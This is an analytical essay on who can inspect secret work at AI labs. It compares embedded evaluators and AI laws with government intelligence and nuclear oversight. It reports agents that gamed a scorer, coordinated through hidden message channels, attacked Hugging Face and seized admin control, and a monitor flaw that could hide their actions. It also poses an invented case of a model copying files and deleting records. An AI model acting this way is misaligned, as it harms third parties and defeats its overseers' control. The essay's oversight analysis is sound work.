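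MI5 apologized to Leveson and his inspectors, and in 2026 it paid Beth compensation to settle a legal claim. Its director general began a program of changes that IPCO will monitor. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5 (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*).

The 2016 Act already gives MI5 staff a lawful way to take serious concerns directly to IPCO. In 2024, while the false account of X remained uncorrected, IPCO received three new disclosures through this channel, about a government department, an executive agency and the prison service.

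## Who can see inside a closed AI lab today, and by what right?

Most outsiders who see secret work at the leading AI companies do so at the company's invitation, under a contract it helped write. The few with a firmer legal claim are mainly company directors and, since August 2026, the European Commission. No American official has a standing right to inspect a lab's safety work the way Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can inspect MI5.

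| Overseer | What it may see | Where the right is written | Who can refuse | Record of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and audit staff | What managers and project lists allow | Company policy | Management | Internal, if any |
| Directors | Records they need for the job | Corporate law | Management, unless a court overrules it | Board papers or a lawsuit |
| Outside evaluators | What the contract covers | Contracts, mostly unpublished | The company | Public only if the contract allows it |
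| US and UK government testers | What the company offers | Voluntary agreements | The company | None required in public |
| European Commission | Documents and models, including source code | EU AI Act | The company, at the risk of a fine | A formal request and any penalty |
| Auditors required by law | Untested, since audits start in 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Untested | Untested |

### Employees and directors

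A safety researcher who is left off a secret project can complain to a manager but usually has no legal right to join it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on it at least every quarter. The law doesn't give staff a right to see work they are kept out of.

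Employees may also be unsure whom they can talk to. OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Either way, an evaluator's permission to interview staff is less useful if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

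In the kind of internal audit unit that Gomez and colleagues describe, the head proposes an audit plan and the board approves it. To reduce the risk of leaks, a company could give auditors different levels of access, limit how long they have it, or make them read the most sensitive material in a controlled workspace. Using its own employees as auditors would also expose fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm, but they would be less independent.

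Many leading developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires each company to make someone responsible for assessing how it manages the most serious risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company chooses who does the assessment.

Directors have the strongest legal right to see inside a lab. Anthropic and the main OpenAI business are both Delaware corporations, and their directors may examine company books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as directors. A court can enforce that right. But a director is unlikely to use it to look into a project they haven't heard about.

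OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was not to sit on the company's own board but could attend its meetings and see the safety information it received.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

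On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had exercises that were impossible because of unintended faults, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

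The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of model usage to analyze the evidence.

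The two sides agreed on seven questions covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercise itself had encouraged them. Both sides agreed to leave out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach had spread, and how well OpenAI was investigating and fixing it.

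Because of these exclusions, the researchers did not examine much of OpenAI's own conduct. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after July 13. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, though almost all the records it examined were from July 7 onward.

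On their first visit, the researchers received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a second, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers estimated that they then had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

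Several things remained out of reach:

- They could not run the internal model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- They had no transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

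The evidence also had weaknesses that better access might not have fixed. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message system's records, agents had gained administrator control over the system. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. The three researchers also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a summary published under the same title, estimated that this model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The researchers caught the model making mistakes and could not be sure it never lied to them.

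OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private version contained more than a hundred quotations. They could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

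They also acknowledged worrying that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said this had affected their judgment in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August the researchers had interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but could not run the main model or examine its training. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence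 of why OpenAI failed to prevent it.

OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But these advisers were working for OpenAI. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post about the findings on the forum LessWrong, wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested legislation to require this after serious incidents.

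### What Anthropic has let evaluators see

The attack led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise more continuous access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic kept model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information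 with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the middle level, evaluators get less information but may also publish without permission. At the lowest level, they investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at this level.

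Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture raises a related problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Because of its other business with Anthropic, Accenture has more to lose from offending the company than METR does, though it may still do the work honestly.

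METR's first detailed findings came from a separate project that began before the pledge. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

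METR's access let it check Anthropic's public statements against private ones. Anthropic's safety policy uses risk reports to explain the dangers of its models. Anthropic published one in August, and METR also read a private version. METR concluded that the public report understated how much development had accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

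Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers therefore learn rather more about what is missing than readers of reports by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which marks its redactions with asterisks.

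Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have provided "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Speeding up other companies is plausibly a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason, because nobody independent of Anthropic ruled on the redactions.

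### What OpenAI has let evaluators see

OpenAI tried a more limited arrangement between July 21 and August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and the company's devices never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

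OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary that OpenAI could redact. In this case, the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader would not know whether anything was missing.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
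- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and will assess its monitoring.
- Transluce, an AI evaluation group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.
- Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

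Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, on agreed claims about agreed models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

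If an employee who is not on that list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager would probably hesitate to start a conversation that the company has to join. The Energy Department's Order 140.1 placed a similar step between its contractors and the nuclear safety board. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

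Under its contract, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo may also explain the effect of any redactions.

These terms fall well short of what Apollo had wanted. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's, because testing a finished model could not have caught the behavior that led to the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

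OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This is a pilot, so access may well improve. But as of late November, OpenAI had not given outsiders the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

### Government testers and regulators

Government testers also rely on invitations. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. So government testers can find serious faults in a system they are allowed to examine,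 but they can't examine one the company withholds, and the company need not publish its reasons for withholding it.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge it in court.

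These powers may not cover everything inside a lab, because the duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission might therefore have found it hard to demand access to the model that most needed investigation.

California's SB 53 covers more internal work but gives the state less access. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state gets documents written by the company but has no general right to go in and check them. If a company redacts its published safety documents, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what was redacted,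 and keep the original text for five years.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Of two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. In those versions, neither bill would have forced a lab to let an auditor in.

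The value of a required audit will depend on how much the auditor can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they see more of the company's secret information and assess the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the lowest level the best that existing assessments achieve, and the top two not yet feasible.

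Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which might do more assessments if companies adopted it. But its criticism of existing contracts fits the terms evaluators have since disclosed. It says companies usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. It also recommends giving the company's board the full report even when the public receives a shorter one, which would let directors read evidence that managers had removed from the published version.

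In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal right, so an evaluator who is refused a document cannot use it to get a court order. It may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

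Government investigators can legally compel labs to provide information when they suspect wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI labs, and it can demand documents and testimony. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the state could obtain records that OpenAI's invited evaluators never saw. A judge could still keep those records from the public to protect trade secrets.

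## Which government access rules would work inside a private AI company?

The government rules most likely to work inside an AI company let the overseer decide what it needs to see and leave a written record when a manager refuses. The US nuclear safety board and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner both have access rights of this kind. A company that copied the rules for Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would gain much less, because its executives could refuse almost any request. But even the better rules are backed by statutes and by legislatures that control money, while a company usually has only contracts and a board of directors to back its rules.

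### One incident under six rules

In an invented example, an unreleased model finds a password it was not supposed to have during an internal test, uses it to copy files from another team's servers, and deletes part of the record. Engineers notice two days later and stop the test. The logs of the incident also reveal something about how the company trained the model, so the chief executive limits access to a list of 40 people, mostly engineers, lawyers and security staff. The list leaves out the head of safety and everyone on the board's safety committee, and nobody tells them it exists.

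In this section, the chief executive stands in for the President, minister or agency head, and the safety committee stands in for the legislature. Legislators did not write any of these rules for companies, so the conclusions are inferences from how each rule works in government.

| Rule | Who learns what | How soon | Who may refuse | Trace of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | The board's chair and the safety committee's chair hear a summary; other committee members learn that a restricted briefing took place | Before a planned action, or "in a timely fashion" afterwards | The chief executive chooses the narrow list and can renew it every 180 days | Written reasons, and a record of who heard and when |
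| Inspector general | The head of internal audit reads the logs | When the auditor hears of the incident and asks | The chief executive, by halting the inquiry | A statement of reasons to the safety committee within seven days |
| Nuclear safety board since the 2019 changes | An outside safety team reads whatever it considers necessary | "Promptly", with no fixed number of days | The company, but only for an individual who lacks vetting or whose duties do not require the logs | Written notice, and a list of refusals every six months |
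| Naval Reactors | The head of safety, who also runs the work, reads everything | Almost at once, from her own staff | Nobody below her | Internal letters and dissents |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | The safety committee may see the file | After the matter is over, with no deadline | The chief executive or a senior colleague | Notice of the refusal, without reasons |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | An outside inspector reads the logs and examines the systems | Before a test that needs approval; otherwise when the company reports its error or an inspector finds it | Nobody, lawfully | A formal demand, and probably a passage in a public report |

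Under the Gang of Eight rule, two directors would be told, but they would have no engineer to explain the news, and the head of safety would still not know. The most useful part of the rule is the notice to the other committee members. A company could copy that part at almost no risk, since it could tell directors that a closed list exists without revealing what is in the logs.

An auditor with an inspector general's rights could read the logs despite the closed list, but would first have to hear about the incident, perhaps through a complaint from one of the 40. Under the statutory timetable for urgent complaints, the safety committee would receive it within three weeks. But the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach Congress, so a company that copied this rule should let the auditor, not the chief executive, deliver the complaint.

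The nuclear safety board's rule would stop the chief executive from deciding that the outside team does not need the logs. However, the team could only advise the company against restarting the test. If the chief executive didn't reply to the team's request, he might also claim that he hadn't refused it, as the Energy Department could in 2026.

Under the Naval Reactors rule, the head of safety would have drawn up the list herself. That would solve her problem but not the committee's, because the committee would learn only what she chose to pass on. She would also be responsible for getting the model finished, and might have approved the test that went wrong.

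The Intelligence and Security Committee's rule would be the least effective inside a private AI company. The chief executive would nominate the committee's members and could deny them the logs by insisting that the investigation was still open.

The Commissioner's rule goes furthest, because an independent reviewer might have questioned the test before it ran. Each of the 40 would also have a duty to hand over what the inspector needed. But MI5 misled a Commissioner who had all these rights, and a company's managers could also mislead an inspector who relied on their description of the test.

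Most of these overseers also need someone to tell them there is something to ask about. Secret government programs sometimes cause visible damage that exposes them, as the mining of Nicaragua's harbors did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company's use of its own models produces no such signals, and that outsiders cannot reliably determine which systems it uses internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the safety rules. This claim is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But in the invented example the model took files from the company itself, so there was no outside victim to complain.

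### What other writers take from nuclear and banking oversight

Writers on AI seem to have borrowed more from nuclear and banking regulators than from intelligence watchdogs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. It specifies that the comparison is to nuclear power, not the nuclear arms race.

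*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some treat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible blueprint. Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. They usually recommend changes to fit AI, such as letting private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision while a public body tests the most dangerous models itself.

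*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest match to the problem of closed lists. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, and it points to industries where inspectors already do this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The slaughterhouse rule gives inspectors unusual leverage, because a company loses money whenever it keeps them out.

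*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that evaluators like those Anthropic has promised to host would still lack most of what makes bank supervision work. It recommends that each lab have a supervisor whom the lab does not pay, who can move from a question to a warning to an order, and who can halt a defined set of actions. It describes an evaluator with only a desk at the lab and the right to publish as an auditor, whose audit comes after the training run.

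Banking is only a partly reassuring precedent, though, because supervisors may have the power to act and still use it too late. In the spring of 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three of the four largest American bank failures by the dollar value of their assets. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with those failures.

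Other writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. According to Hatz, critics object that AI is software that spreads easily and is hard to monitor, that it develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the work, and that there is no agreement on its dangers like the one on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Many of these objections target proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that a trained model may be intangible, but training one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. It also finds considerable agreement among the main governments that advanced AI could threaten national security, though it concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus.

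The objection about software matters less for overseers who already work inside a company, because they don't have to find a hidden data center. The objection about private companies is harder to answer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the state's small role in AI as a break from its role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Each government rule in the table depends on the state either running the secret program or being able to pass a law about it.

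Hatz concludes that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because we learn something by finding out why it fails. Differences between a government and a company can make a policy easier or harder to transfer.

### Contracts in place of statutes

An evaluator that relies on a contract for access is generally in a weaker position than an overseer that relies on a statute, because the company can decline to sign, insist on exceptions, or let the agreement expire. An evaluator that is denied the logs could sue for breach of contract, but it would still need the company's cooperation for the rest of its work.

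Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned companies to bad publicity and legal claims, while companies that refuse avoid both. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to sign, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that outsiders most need.

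The same paper recommends giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models act as their developers intend. Equal access would not be enough in the invented example, because the head of safety has been shut out too. The paper also recommends that the company grant any additional request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. This would help more, because the chief executive would then have to explain in writing why 40 people needed the logs and the evaluator did not.

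One advantage of a contract is that it can be much more precise than most statutes. For example, the nuclear safety board has a right to "prompt" access, but the statute doesn't set a number of days. In a contract, a company and an evaluator could agree that five days of silence counts as a refusal, that each refusal goes to the safety committee, and that a named arbitrator settles disputes.

The federal government may not need a new law to see some of this information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies share information through secure channels (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). That would help officials who decided to ask, but it would not give a company's own safety staff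 any right to the logs.

### Who pays the overseer, and who can dismiss it

Congress could punish the CIA for mining Nicaragua's harbors by cutting off money for the campaign. Oversight is harder inside a company because a safety committee has no comparable power unless the rest of the board agrees, and the other directors may be just as eager as the managers to finish the next model.

Customers and insurers might supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for defense and health care. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves, as well as by whether they meet the minimum rules. An insurer could charge more to an AI company that refuses to show its safety committee incident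 logs. But the insurer would have to know about the refusals, so the company would need to keep a list of them and share it.

How a company pays its evaluators also affects how freely they can criticize it. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, if every large lab paid a fixed fee into a common fund, no single lab could cut off an evaluator's funding.

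Management can drop an outside evaluator it dislikes by not hiring it again. Statutes did not protect the government watchdogs who were dismissed in January 2025. A company could give an evaluator some of the Commissioner's stronger protection by setting a long fixed term and requiring management to give the safety committee its reasons before ending the contract early.

Giving the overseer the power to halt work would probably help more than either of those protections. Under most of the rules in the table, a delay hurts the overseer rather than the company, because the company carries on while the overseer waits for an answer. If the company could not restart the test until the evaluator had read the logs, the chief executive would have a strong reason to hand them over quickly. Companies will resist giving anyone this power, and an overcautious evaluator could do real commercial damage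 with it, so the company and the evaluator would need to agree in advance on the few actions it covers.

### Trade secrets in place of state secrets

Outsiders can obtain a company's secrets more easily than a government's. The President's constitutional authority over classified information does not protect a chief executive's closed list. A court can order the company to produce the logs, a regulator with the right powers can demand them, and investors who sue the company may obtain them as evidence. The company does not make the final decision about disclosure, though a judge can limit who reads the logs.

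The prospect of a lawsuit can also make a company more secretive. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company lawyer who knows of that case may advise the chief executive to brief the safety committee orally and give it nothing in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to tell the company, where the law allows, about any legal demand for their records, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

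The secrecy a company can justify depends on what the information reveals. Toner thinks companies should share several kinds of information with the public, the government or a confidential auditor, including safety test results, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and data on how far AI is automating their research. She argues that these overlap very little with the secrets a competitor would most want, such as a model's architecture or training steps.

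The invented logs contain both kinds of information, so her distinction does not completely settle who should read them. But she also points out that commercially sensitive information is already inside the company, where spies can try to steal it, and that any extra risk should be judged against that existing risk. Adding the head of safety and a committee of three would increase the number of readers from 40 to 44, which seems unlikely to make an acceptable risk unacceptable.

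Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, argued the opposite when he opened a hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). He said the government should not force companies to disclose trade secrets "under the guise of transparency", because doing so would discourage innovation and help foreign adversaries. He dismissed the usual safeguard, a protective order, as "just a promise". Toner testified at the same hearing that the government has a national security interest in both protecting the labs' secrets and understanding what they build, and that it can pursue both together, according to the text published by CSET, her center at Georgetown. Issa's argument is a good reason not to put training methods on a public website, but it has little force against showing logs to a company's own directors.

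Governments could also lose the advantage of dealing with ordinary trade secrets if they make AI oversight itself secret. In August 2026 the White House said it had discussed a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor reported that labs are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, though its columnist doubted that the government had developed much of a method to keep secret. The Cato Institute (2026) accepted that some test details should stay classified but saw no justification for hiding which models the framework covers or what criteria the testers use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes its own Aya Ibrahim in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* as saying that the public could not judge the quality of the tests or see who was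 shaping them. If the government also classified the results, a lab's safety staff might need security clearances to read an assessment of their own model.

### Leaks, and employees who speak out

An official who leaks classified information may go to prison. A company can fire or sue a leaker, but most careless disclosures are not crimes. Deliberate theft can be a crime. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential information while working at Google. Toner described him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

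The weaker penalties give companies a fair reason to be cautious. Toner notes that a valuable research secret may be only a sentence long and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to their next employer. Company laptops and locked rooms cannot prevent that. She also thinks state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring their staff as closely as they would need to.

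Companies can reduce the risk without excluding overseers. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before an AI evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move immediately. They also note that governments must consent to the individual inspectors the IAEA sends. A lab could have the same right to object to a particular person, without the right to withhold a whole category of documents.

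Weaker penalties also help oversight by making it easier for employees to speak up. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies publicly called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Intelligence officers would be very unlikely to publish a letter about their own programs in such numbers.

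But signing a letter about policy is much safer than revealing what is in a closed set of logs. If one of the 40 revealed that, they could lose their job and face a lawsuit. Toner told the Senate that existing whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity. The company in the example may have broken no law. She supports the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts with evaluators to preserve whistleblowing rights. They expect evaluators working in the building to hear concerns in casual conversation that employees have not raised with management, though they warn that some staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions somewhere the evaluators can't see.

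### Rival companies and too few evaluators

Unlike Naval Reactors, an AI company has to worry about losing customers to a competitor while it investigates a fault. Its chief executive may fear that a month's pause will let a rival release a better model first, and may then treat the incident as less serious than it was.

A rule that applied to every lab would remove much of this disadvantage. The labs could try to write one themselves, but competition law may make that difficult. Toner reports that company lawyers already recommend limiting cooperation against security threats in case it creates antitrust liability, and she asked the Justice Department for clearer guidance on such cooperation. Lawyers might be equally wary of an agreement among rivals about when to stop a test.

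Competition helps an evaluator by providing several companies to compare, whereas a legislator who oversees the CIA has no equivalent agency to compare it with. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a single report on the risks of their internal AI use, and METR did not need their approval to publish. But competition may also make companies hesitate to show their logs to an evaluator who will be working at a competitor's office the next month.

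There are also very few people who can do this work. In March 2026 METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring by sending one person for three weeks, whereas the nuclear safety board has about 110 staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing and managing conflicts of interest rather than barring everyone with past ties to an AI company, which they think would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Those measures might improve quality, but they would not quickly produce more people with the technical skills to audit an AI company.

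### Deadlines that are too slow

Government oversight often follows a fixed schedule, such as the Gang of Eight's 180-day review, that would be far too slow for an AI company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. If a company waited 180 days to review its list of 40, it might already have replaced the model.

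An inspector general has up to 14 days to review an urgent complaint. Even that may be too long, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a week after the exercise began. The Intelligence and Security Committee's rule fits worst because it depends on an operation being over, and a model that staff use every day may never reach that point.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, a public report at least every three months, and an immediate investigation after a serious incident. During METR's work at Anthropic, the company fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it. An evaluator who visited twice a year might not have found the gap for months, although one quick repair doesn't prove that continuous access works. Evaluators who stay in one company for years may become too friendly with its staff, so Charnock's team also suggests that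 colleagues from outside the company periodically review the evaluators' findings.

### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent's work can be much easier to reconstruct than a person's, because a company can record each command the agent gives and much of the reasoning it writes down. Nobody can replay a conversation two CIA officers had in 1985. If the agent's logs are complete, an overseer does not have to rely on anyone's memory.

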